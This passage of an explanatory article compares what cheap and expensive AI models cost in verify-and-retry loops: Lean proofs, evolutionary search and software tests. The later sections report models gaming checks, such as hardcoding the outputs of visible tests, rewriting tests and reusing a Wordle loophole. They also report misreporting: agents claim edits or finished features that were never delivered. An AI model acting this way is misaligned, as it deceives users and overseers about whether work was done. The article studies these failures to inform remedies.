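| Contest problems, GVS5H loop | GPT-5.6 Luna: 81.2%, 1.5 cents per problem | GPT-5.6 Terra: 88.0%, 11.7 cents | 8 times |
| Security repairs, four attempts | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 73.6%, 16 cents per project | Claude Opus 5.5: 79.2%, $7.40 | 46 times |
| Rails tasks, single runs | GLM 5.3 Flash: 83%, 5 cents per run | Grok 4.6: 83%, about 79 cents | 15 times |

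The cheap model cost less in all three tests. It solved as many tasks as the expensive model in one and fell behind by about six or seven points in the other two. But in another comparison, on CWE-bench, the cheap DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The average can hide a larger difference on hard tasks. Arize and Fireworks ran ten models on 40 Terminal-Bench tasks, with six attempts at each task and an automatic test suite to grade them. Cheaper models handled much of the easy work efficiently, but the hardest tasks still needed the strongest models. This is another vendor test, since both companies sell services to AI developers and Fireworks sells access to models. The results are consistent with the blind spots found in other studies, and they favor escalating to stronger models over using a cheap model for everything.

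Some models are too weak for retrying to be useful. Couch (2026), in *8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding*, ran five small models on a laptop and gave each ten attempts at one simple code reorganization. The two largest, with about 8 and 9 billion parameters, succeeded eight and six times respectively. The three with 4 billion or fewer never succeeded. Ten straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, but the way two of these models failed makes a rate that high unlikely. One never used an editing tool, although it usually reported making the change. The other answered every time without opening any files.

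Extra checking within an attempt also doesn't replace another attempt. In the August report by Ruby on Rails (2026), GLM 5.3 ran the test suite about 20 times per attempt, while most models ran it three to six times. The extra runs used more tokens, but how often a model ran the tests didn't predict how many tasks it solved.

Giving both models the same number of attempts still favors the expensive one, because its attempts cost much more. At roughly equal spending, GPT-5.4 nano tied with Opus 4.5 when AI judges had to choose the patch, and gpt-5-mini produced a longer list of bugs than GPT-5.5, though its list was unvalidated. In the GVS5H study, Terra's loop cost nearly eight times as much as one pass of Luna's. Luna trailed by 6.8 points after one pass, and a few more attempts at the problems it failed might have closed that gap, if the public examples could be used to identify those problems.

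## What do proof checking and scored search show?

Formal proof suits a generate-and-verify loop unusually well because checking a proof takes little compute and is almost never wrong. In 2026, a low-priced model working with the Lean proof checker proved 670 of 672 university competition problems for about 17 cents each. Scored search, in which a program scores each design and the model is run repeatedly to beat the best score so far, is less favorable. Cheap models make much of the early progress, but they can cost more overall than higher-priced models when the target score is high.

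### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. But a file can compile without proving the theorem, because a model can write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that guards against both. The service rebuilds the user's original file separately and confirms that the model hasn't changed the theorem or any definition it depends on. It then rejects every "sorry" and every axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, and checks the proof with the kernel again.

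Unless it has a bug, a proof checker accepts no invalid proofs of the theorem as written, though that may not be the theorem the user meant. An accepted proof is therefore as trustworthy on a weak model's ten-thousandth attempt as on a strong model's first. Faulty tests limit the precision of other loops by letting some wrong answers through, but that limit doesn't apply here.

Checking also adds little overhead. In Eureka's single-agent runs, the model's generation took 86% of the time and calls to Lean took 9%. *Compile to Compress* (2026), which describes a prover that runs one Lean check per attempt, calls the overhead of checking negligible compared with running the model.

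### Small provers against large ones

In 2025, the leading open provers were models trained specifically to write Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) introduced a model with 671 billion parameters. On MiniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, the model proved 61.9% of the problems with one attempt at each, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. Going from one attempt to 32 added 20.5 percentage points, and going from 32 to 8,192 added 6.5.

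A few months later, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) presented two much smaller models that did better with the same number of attempts. The table also includes results on PutnamBench, a harder set of problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

| Prover | Parameters | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 22 with 32 attempts, 47 with 1,024 |
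| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 billion | 84.6% | not listed |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 32 billion | 88.1% | 43 with 32 attempts |
| The same, with self-correction | 32 billion | 90.4% | 57 with 32 attempts, 86 with 184 |

In self-correction, the model reads Lean's error messages and repairs its proof. With this feedback, the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model solved more Putnam problems in 32 attempts than DeepSeek's prover solved in 1,024. Despite the difference in total parameters, the Goedel model isn't much cheaper to run per token, because DeepSeek's prover uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel model is much cheaper per token.

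Mass sampling was expensive even with an open model. *Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates that 1,024 attempts at a Putnam problem with DeepSeek's prover used 6.9 million tokens and cost about $18.30 on rented hardware. The prover solved 47 of the 672 problems, so the average cost was roughly $260 per problem solved.

Extra attempts also soon brought little improvement. *FormalMATH* (2025) tested an earlier Goedel prover on its own set of problems, and the prover solved 46.70% with 32 attempts and 49.41% with 3,200. Better training helped more than making 100 times as many attempts. By May 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model from *OProver* (2026) beat the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover on all five benchmarks tested, including PutnamBench, where it scored 9.0% against 5.0% with 32 attempts.

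A small prover can still be expensive to run. *SorryDB* (2026) collected unfinished proofs from real Lean projects and estimated what each model's attempts cost. The total was $1,227 for Goedel-Prover-V2 and $1,101 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus costs far more per token, but Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote four times as much text.

### Cheap general models with Lean

By late 2026, low-priced general models had overtaken these specialized provers. Eureka runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without extra training for proofs. The model has up to 10,000 turns to edit a Lean file, try steps, read the errors and search Lean's mathematical library. If a run ends without a proof, a new one starts from the saved file and notes. One Eureka attempt can therefore include hundreds of checks, whereas one attempt by a 2025 prover was usually a single complete proof.

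First attempts proved 85.7% of PutnamBench, and restarts raised this to 99.7%. The average cost was 17 cents per problem, including failures, at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Among the other systems that proved at least 99% and reported a cost, one, also built on DeepSeek models, reported the same cost, and the rest reported between $3.52 and $74 per problem. Each team calculated its own costs, so the comparison is rough, but a twentyfold gap is hard to explain by differences in accounting alone.

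Half of the solved Putnam problems cost 8 cents or less, but the problem at the 99th percentile cost 18 times as much and took more than nine hours. Eureka did less well on graduate-level probability, where it proved 354 of 450 theorems. Nearly all the failures involved objects that Lean's library doesn't yet define. Across all eight benchmarks, 27% of the money went on the 6% of entries that Eureka never proved.

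Some of the progress since 2025 comes from the design of the loop. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash in two loops with a limit of $20 per problem. A loop that rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems. Their own loop, which let the model make small edits and see the errors immediately, solved 69.

Two studies compared models under the same conditions. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas, the smaller results that make up a longer proof. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 49 at 53 cents per proved lemma, including the cost of failed attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 47 at 4 cents, and Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo proved all 52 at 8 cents. The scores are too close to rank the models, but the cost per proved lemma differs by a factor of 13.

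The other study concerns proofs about software. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,007 programming contest solutions into 1,325 theorems, each stating that a program meets its specification. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The team then tried nine models, including Opus, on ten of the theorems at five levels of reasoning effort. For seven of the models, the table shows the cheapest effort level at which the model proved the most theorems.

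| Model | Effort | Theorems proved | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | extra high | 8 of 10 | $0.17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low | 10 of 10 | $0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 10 of 10 | $0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | medium | 10 of 10 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 10 of 10 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 10 of 10 | $2.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | low | 10 of 10 | $3.59 |

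Luna proved nothing at low or medium effort, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts at any setting. Repeated failure can therefore come from the effort setting as well as from the model. On the ten theorems that had cost the most in a later run, Haiku 5.5 stopped without a proof within about two minutes each at low effort, but proved all ten at its two highest settings.

Serbanuta and colleagues then ran a cascade on the whole set. Luna tried every theorem first and proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, 64% less than the $1,792 for Opus alone, but the true saving is somewhat smaller because 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions have no usage record. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of 3, partly because of interruptions to the run.

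The cascade may not have been the cheapest option. At 39 cents per theorem, GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have cost about $520 for the whole set. That estimate is based on only ten theorems, too few to rely on, but it is a reason to compare a cascade with a mid-priced model as well as the most expensive one. Asymptotic, the company behind the study, makes the verifier, so it has a reason to show that proofs are affordable but no obvious reason to prefer any model.

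The gap between cheap and expensive models is larger on harder mathematics. In Moalla and colleagues' loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50 of 100 formalized research conjectures that people had already settled, with a spending limit of under 30 cents per problem, and 64 at $4.89. GPT-5.6 Sol needed a limit of almost $9 to solve 66, but solved 78 with a higher limit. On 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, DeepSeek solved 43 with a limit of $14.35 per problem, and Sol solved 90 at $38. DeepSeek was the better value for the easier half of the conjectures, but spending more on it solved few of the harder ones.

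### The price of a machine-checked repair

Unlike the VeriContest theorems, ordinary bug reports don't come with specifications, so someone has to state formally what the repaired code should do before anyone can prove a repair correct. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and measured how much proof adds to the cost of a repair by Claude Opus 4.8. The figures below are averages over four runs with Nagini, an automatic verifier for Python.

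| What Opus 4.8 had to work with | Tasks passed | Input tokens per repaired task |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report | 85% | 235,000 |
| The bug report and the places to change | 92% | 152,000 |
| The bug report, with its own specification and proof required | 84% | 516,000 |
| A correct specification, with proof required | 95% | 368,000 |

When the model had to write its own specification, adding a proof more than doubled the tokens used, but the model repaired no more tasks. The problem was the specification rather than the proof. In a related test, almost every program passed the check against the model's own specification, but the specification often left out part of what the bug report required.

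Giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate by ten percentage points and the tokens used per repair by about 57%. Much of the gain came from learning which functions needed changing. Telling the model this without giving it a specification raised the success rate by seven points and reduced token use.

However, the tests understate the value of a proof. The success rate of the unaided patches fell from 85% to 58% when an auditor model searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the known correct patches. Patches that Opus proved against the supplied specification can't fail this way on any input the specification covers, if the formal version matches the Python code.

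These costs exclude writing the correct specifications, which Ma and colleagues' system did with access to the correct patch. The study also tested only one expensive model. The VeriContest results suggest that a cheap model could write many of the proofs once a good specification exists.

### How evolutionary search works

Many useful design problems have no single right answer. Suppose the shop wants a program that plans shorter delivery routes. A script can score any candidate program by running it on past days' orders and measuring how much driving it saves over the current planner.

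An evolutionary search starts with a pool of one or more working programs. The script picks a good one, puts it in a prompt with its score and perhaps a few other programs, and asks a model to improve it. The script then runs the new program on the past orders, adds it to the pool if it works and scores well, and picks again. The search ends when a program reaches the target or the budget runs out.

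A search that always edits the current best program can get stuck, because every edit may make that program worse even when a different approach would do better. Many systems therefore keep some weaker programs that work differently. *LEVI* (2026) describes a system that spends a small part of its budget on a deliberately varied set of starting programs. It then groups later candidates by the kind of method they use, so a program that uses a new method doesn't have to beat the best existing program to be kept.

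Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this approach well known in 2023. It evolved short programs that build mathematical objects, including larger cap sets (collections of points in a grid with no three in a line) than anyone had found before. According to LEVI's description, it did this without one of the largest models of its day. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, edits much longer programs and combines a fast, cheap Gemini model with a stronger one. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) describes a long series of successors, many of them designed to make better use of a fixed budget.

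Several 2026 systems run mostly or entirely on cheap models. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, which all cost 15 cents per million input tokens and at most 60 cents per million output tokens. *FrugalEvo* (2026), which combines several models and reuses cached text to save money, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on all four mathematical tasks where a comparison was possible. Those results were already known by then, which made them easier to aim for.

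### What a target score costs

Suppose the loop makes independent attempts, each with a random score S, and stops at the first one that reaches a threshold t. The expected number of attempts is

1 / P(S ≥ t)

This is the same formula as for a pass-or-fail check, but the success rate now depends on the score threshold. For example, suppose a cheap model's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an expensive model's scores average 70 with the same spread. Checks are free, and an attempt costs 1 unit with the cheap model and 80 with the expensive one, which is the price ratio between the top and bottom models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

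| Target score | Cheap attempts needed | Expensive attempts needed | Cost with cheap model | Cost with expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.3 | 1.2 | 6 | 95 |
| 70 | 44 | 2 | 44 | 160 |
| 80 | 741 | 6.3 | 741 | 504 |
| 90 | 31,600 | 44 | 31,600 | 3,500 |

The cheap model costs less for target scores up to about 78. Beyond that, every ten points multiplies its cost by more than the previous ten did, and its eightyfold price advantage soon disappears. If each check costs money, the expensive model becomes the better choice at a lower target. Real scores may not follow a bell curve. The cost of reaching a high target depends on how many unusually good candidates each model produces, which a small trial may not reveal.

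Feedback reduces the number of attempts needed by shifting the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the cheap model starts from the best program so far, and its new candidates score around that program's level with the same spread of 10. Each 10-point gain then takes about six attempts, so going from 50 to 80 takes at most 19 attempts on average, compared with 741 independent ones.

Real searches gain much less, because most edits to a good program make it worse and because feedback makes each attempt use more tokens. The prompt has to include the current program and part of the pool, and both grow as the search continues. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) gave evolution and repeated sampling the same number of tokens, which was enough for sampling to make roughly six times as many attempts. On 12 of the 15 combinations of search strategy and task,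 evolution won by 5% or less.

Feedback seems to matter more on some tasks. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 attempts per run. Evolution kept finding better programs throughout, while plain prompting gained little after its first few attempts. The comparison counted attempts instead of tokens, which favors evolution. But plain prompting had almost stopped improving, so six times as many attempts probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

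The same budget can also cover a few long searches or many short ones. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks and found that the best split depended on the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, one strategy looked worst with a single starting program but was the best with forty. The best strategy at one budget may therefore not be the best at another.

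### Cheap and expensive models in the same search

The threshold calculation suggests using cheap models early, when almost any improvement counts, and expensive ones once improvements become rare. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports that cheap models achieve a substantial part of strong models' early progress at much lower cost. Its system therefore has a cheap model build a pool of programs, then gives the best ones to a strong model. *SpecEvo* (2026) uses cheap models for most of the exploration and calls a strong model when the search history suggests one is needed.

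The system in *LEVI* instead uses cheap models to refine existing programs and a larger model to propose fundamentally different ones. A team running its own search could reasonably bring in a stronger model when the score stops rising.

*CASCoDe* (Wei, Liu and Pan, 2026) describes a system that arranges the parts of an amplifier on a chip and tries to make it as small as possible. Standard design software checks that each layout follows the manufacturing rules and matches the intended circuit, and a simulation checks its electrical performance. The paper compares Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra on five circuits, with the same instructions, tools and budget for each model.

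All three models produced layouts that passed the manufacturing and circuit-matching checks on all five circuits. Astra's layouts were within about 6% of Opus's in area, while Sonnet's were 1.2 to 2 times as large as Opus's. Sonnet's layout for the most complex amplifier also failed the performance requirement. Sonnet would pass on every circuit if the target were only a legal layout, but on none if the target were the area that Opus achieved.

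The paper gives no dollar costs, but we can estimate the difference from its token counts. Across the five circuits, Sonnet used about 3.4 million tokens and Opus 2.2 million. Sonnet's list price is half that of Opus, so its total bill would have been roughly a quarter lower if both had a similar mix of input and output. That saving is small given that Sonnet's circuits take up nearly twice the area. Sonnet is a mid-priced model, so the test doesn't show how a model at an eightieth of the top price would do.

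The tools mattered as much as the choice of model. When the team removed the ready-made layout actions and left Opus with the basic software, its layouts for the four circuits it finished were 1.1 to 3.8 times as large.

### Why the best score is usually too good

A candidate's measured score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, so the highest scorer in a large search has usually been lucky.

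Suppose 100 route planners are all exactly as good as the shop's current one, but testing them on a small sample of days adds an independent random error to each measured saving, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 100 will appear to save 12.5% of the driving. If a planner must appear to save at least 10% to pass, each has only a 2.3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 90%.

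The winner is usually overrated even when the planners really do differ. If their true savings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the error, the best of 100 will appear about 17.7 points above average. Only half of that lead is real, because quality and luck contribute equally to the differences in scores. In general, if true quality has variance τ² and the error has variance σ², and both follow a bell curve, the real share of the lead is

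τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The shop can correct for this by testing the winner again on days that the search never used. The error in the new score didn't affect which planner the script chose, so the new score is right on average. Requiring a planner to pass both tests cuts the chance of accepting a useless one within 100 attempts from 90% to about 5%. But if the shop retests twenty finalists and picks the one with the highest new score, that score will also be too high, and the shop will need a third set of days to get a fair estimate.

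*From Frontier to Frugal*, by Akbar, Qu and colleagues, is a small example of why repeated measurements matter. They had Claude Haiku 3 evolve its own instructions for mathematics questions, at a cost of 4 cents per search. In the main result, accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. Three separate searches reached 78%, 70.5% and 75.75%, an average of 74.75%. Every search improved on the starting instructions, but the expected gain is nearer 8 points than 10. The evolved instructions also grew from 13 words to 467, which makes every later question more expensive.

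Evaluating a program again corrects for a lucky score but not for a faulty scoring rule. In the comparison of search strategies by tokens, the best program for scheduling transactions scored five times the baseline because the scorer accepted a schedule with only 3 of the 300 transactions. Running the same scorer again would have given the same result, so the researchers had to add a rule about how many transactions a program must cover and rescore the programs from both methods.

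### Easy to check, hard to find

A cheap check lowers the cost of each attempt but doesn't change how many attempts the search needs. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, shows that a search can need many attempts even when each one is cheap to check. It concerns maps made of polynomials, such as three formulas that turn each point (x, y, z) into another point. The rates of change of these formulas combine into a single quantity, the Jacobian determinant. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

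By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a computer calculates the determinant and confirms that it is constant, then confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

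Brute force is hopeless because there are too many maps to try. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree 5 or less, have 168 coefficients in total. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^80 maps, too many for any faster check to make the search feasible. Tao's remark therefore means that a fast check is no evidence that a cheap language model could have found the counterexample. The remark doesn't rule that out, though, because such a model guesses far better than brute force.

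Strong models solved other hard problems in 2026 by working for a long time with feedback from a checker. Moalla and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 formal statements selected as open problems, and it settled eight. Across all their experiments, the longest successful attempts took up to 95 hours of active work. They also describe OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. These efforts also used a lot of repeated work and feedback, but with models that were more likely to make progress at each step.

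It is less clear whether a large budget for such problems is better spent on one long attempt or several shorter ones. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Moalla and colleagues found that one long attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Matching that rate with up to three shorter attempts cost $202. At higher budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single long one.

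Several models can also share the work of a large proof. In Asher and colleagues' system, a strong model plans the proof and cheap models prove the individual lemmas. A team used the system for much of a formal proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry. In the last two weeks, one researcher finished the proof outside the system by directing Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. By then, the team had found that swarms of unsupervised agents were more effective than agents guided by users.

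## What can a passed check leave out?

A passed check can leave out any requirement that nobody wrote into it. A program can pass every test and still be too untidy to maintain or too poorly structured to reuse. Retrying can make this worse, because each attempt is another chance to pass through a gap in the check without solving the task. The cost of running the loop also excludes the people who build the check and review the results, who can cost far more than the model.

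Faulty tests can let wrong answers through, but a verifier that works as intended can also leave something out. Even a machine-checked proof establishes only the theorem as written.

### A library that nobody can use

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table, which shows sortable rows on a web page, for a different web framework. The agents had the complete original as their specification and had to deliver a library of code that other programmers could plug into their own websites. In 12 of the 18 runs, they could also use 222 automatic tests, each of which compared one behavior with the original. The tests worked by clicking on a page, so they ran on a demo that the agent built.

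One run with Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 222 tests, and columns in its demo resized correctly. But the agent had put the working resize code in the demo instead of the library, so a programmer who installed the library would not get the feature. One run with GPT-5.5 passed 221 tests but delivered no library, only a demo in a single 1,758-line file. Its closing message still listed sorting, selection and resizing as finished.

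The tests were sound, since the original passes all 222 and any faithful copy would too. But they didn't check whether each behavior came from the library or from the demo. To find out, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In another GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after this change, so the demo wasn't using the library's resizing code.

Access to the tests improved the libraries' behavior, but seven of the 12 runs with access bypassed or omitted at least one of the library's four main functions. None of the six runs without access did this, though their libraries passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. The study covered only one task and two agents, so it can't show how often agents bypass or omit main functions.

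### Would maintainers accept the patch?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers ordinary bug fixes. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without being told who wrote it. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

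The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so rejections partly reflect taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing every model's merge rate by 68%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Some had poor code quality, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

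If half of all passing patches are unusable, a usable patch costs twice as much as a passing one. The increase is the same for cheap and expensive models if equal shares of their passing patches are usable, but METR didn't test any of the cheapest models, so we can't tell from its study whether they are. The study also gave each model only one attempt, without the chance to respond to the review that human programmers usually get. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems.

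The benchmark's tests also reject some correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features that the task description didn't mention in another 18.8%. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.

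The audit covered tasks with frequent failures, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. On such a task, the user pays for correct patches that the loop discards until one happens to match the unstated requirement. The model may produce that match from memory, since OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the benchmark's published solutions.

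OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

### Why retries also find loopholes

A loop keeps whatever passes, so each retry is another chance to find a solution or a loophole. Scored search makes this worse because a loophole can score higher than a genuine but incomplete solution.

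In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features, as real use would. In one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later attempt just looked up the correct outputs for the visible tests in a stored table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests.

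Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a second table.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between test results and realistic use. In an earlier study included with the paper, agents tried to speed up code for graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks showed a gain on the agent's own test but no gain in realistic use. After 100 steps, that share had risen to 57.8%.

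A lower score on hidden tests doesn't prove that an agent exploited the visible ones, because the hidden cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, includes one on designing concrete buildings. The agents' scores fell further on its hidden cases than the best-known designs' scores did, but about half of that excess was related to the size of the buildings. Zhao and colleagues reply that their own hidden tests add no new requirements and that a reference program passes both sets. Combining features is still harder than building them separately, so I expect much of the gap between their visible and hidden scores to be ordinary failure. Whether the agent exploited the tests or just failed, the user gets a program that passes the visible tests but doesn't work.

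Feedback can also carry a loophole from one attempt to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the answer. Models often took several games to discover the loophole, but once they had used it, they were much more likely to use it again. This may be partly because some models were more inclined to cheat throughout. Starting every attempt with a clean prompt prevents loopholes from carrying over, but it discards useful error messages.

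### Do cheap or expensive models exploit tests more?

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating directly by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. They told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an honest attempt had to fail and every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered software tasks, but only 2.9% of programming contest problems altered in the same way. Some models rewrote the tests, and others wrote code with special handling for the tested cases.

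Letting models submit several times with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of software tasks, and the success rate from 80% to 83% on the unaltered tasks.

More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. By contrast, nearly every model in *SpecBench* did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones.

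The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Tasks in *ImpossibleBench* have no honest solution, so a model needs some skill to pass at all. *SpecBench* tasks do have one, and a strong model is more likely to find it. So a programmer with a solvable task and decent tests has more reason to doubt a pass from a cheap model than from an expensive one. If the tests are wrong, as OpenAI's audits suggest they often are, an expensive model may be more likely to pass by cheating. Neither study sorted models by price, so these conclusions are inferred from capability.

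### What the remedies cost

In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered honest performance, because the models lost useful feedback. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. The models could no longer rewrite the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

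A team can show the model some tests and keep others for a final check. The hidden tests lose their value if the loop retries whenever a patch fails them, because it then selects patches that pass them too. Hiding the tests' code doesn't help when the tests omit a requirement. The agents in *Building to the Test* saw only the names and results of the tests, and still neglected the library.

Tests written after a patch can't have influenced it, but someone has to write new ones for each result. AI models can do this cheaply, but often do it badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models write test suites in one go, without reasoning first. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs because the models invented requirements. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program solved most of this problem but left only 5% to 39% of the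 suites. Replacing the wrong expected answers with a correct program's output produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites.

Both repairs need a program that already gives the right answers. A team translating working software into another language has one. The shop with the leap-day bug has one only for ordinary dates, because its old code gets 29 February wrong.

Stricter instructions cost little and sometimes greatly reduce cheating. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On software tasks, letting GPT-5 hand the problem to a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, and someone has to deal with the problems that models hand over.

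The instructions in *Building to the Test* always asked for reusable parts instead of a demo. In half of the runs with tests, they also warned the agent not to treat the tests as the goal. Claude used its library properly in all three of its runs with this warning. GPT-5.5 ran the tests in two of its three and bypassed most of the library in both.

A stricter specification can turn an unstated requirement into a test. The customer could have decided how other programs would call the table library, then tested the library with the customer's own demo. That takes design work before the first attempt, and more tests don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests of combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

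Large test suites can also omit a whole category of requirements. A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. But it also accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected, because the suite checked only valid ones.

### Work without an exact check

Reports, legal memos and financial models rarely have a test suite. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks such work by looking for evidence in the task's own files. One model produces ten attempts and then checks them itself, without a reference answer.

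Suppose a task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final one. All three give the figure in dollars. The first part of *VeriHarness* examines claims on which the attempts differ. It finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. The second part challenges claims on which every attempt agrees. It finds from the source that the currency should be euros. A fresh session of the model then reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

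Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of office and coding tasks, with two models.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash, average score | Claude Opus 4.8, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Model with file access picks one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness picks one | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness picks and corrects one | 53.4 | 56.1 |
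| Perfect choice from the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Flash with VeriHarness scored 3.8 points more than a single attempt by Opus. That lead comes from one set of professional tasks, APEX-Agents, where a single attempt by Flash already scored 12 points more than Opus. On the other four sets, their averages are almost identical, at 53.0 and 53.1.

Picking an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting it as well cost about three times as much. Making the ten attempts cost more, about $40 on average, since the team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. The full procedure costs more than ten times as much as one attempt and adds about six points, which could be reasonable for an important contract but is a lot to spend on a routine memo.

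Comparing attempts can't expose an error they all share. On APEX-Agents, Opus's ten attempts agreed completely on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed answers were wrong. They disagreed on another 775 claims. At least one attempt had the right answer for 74% of these, but the most common answer was right for only 47%.

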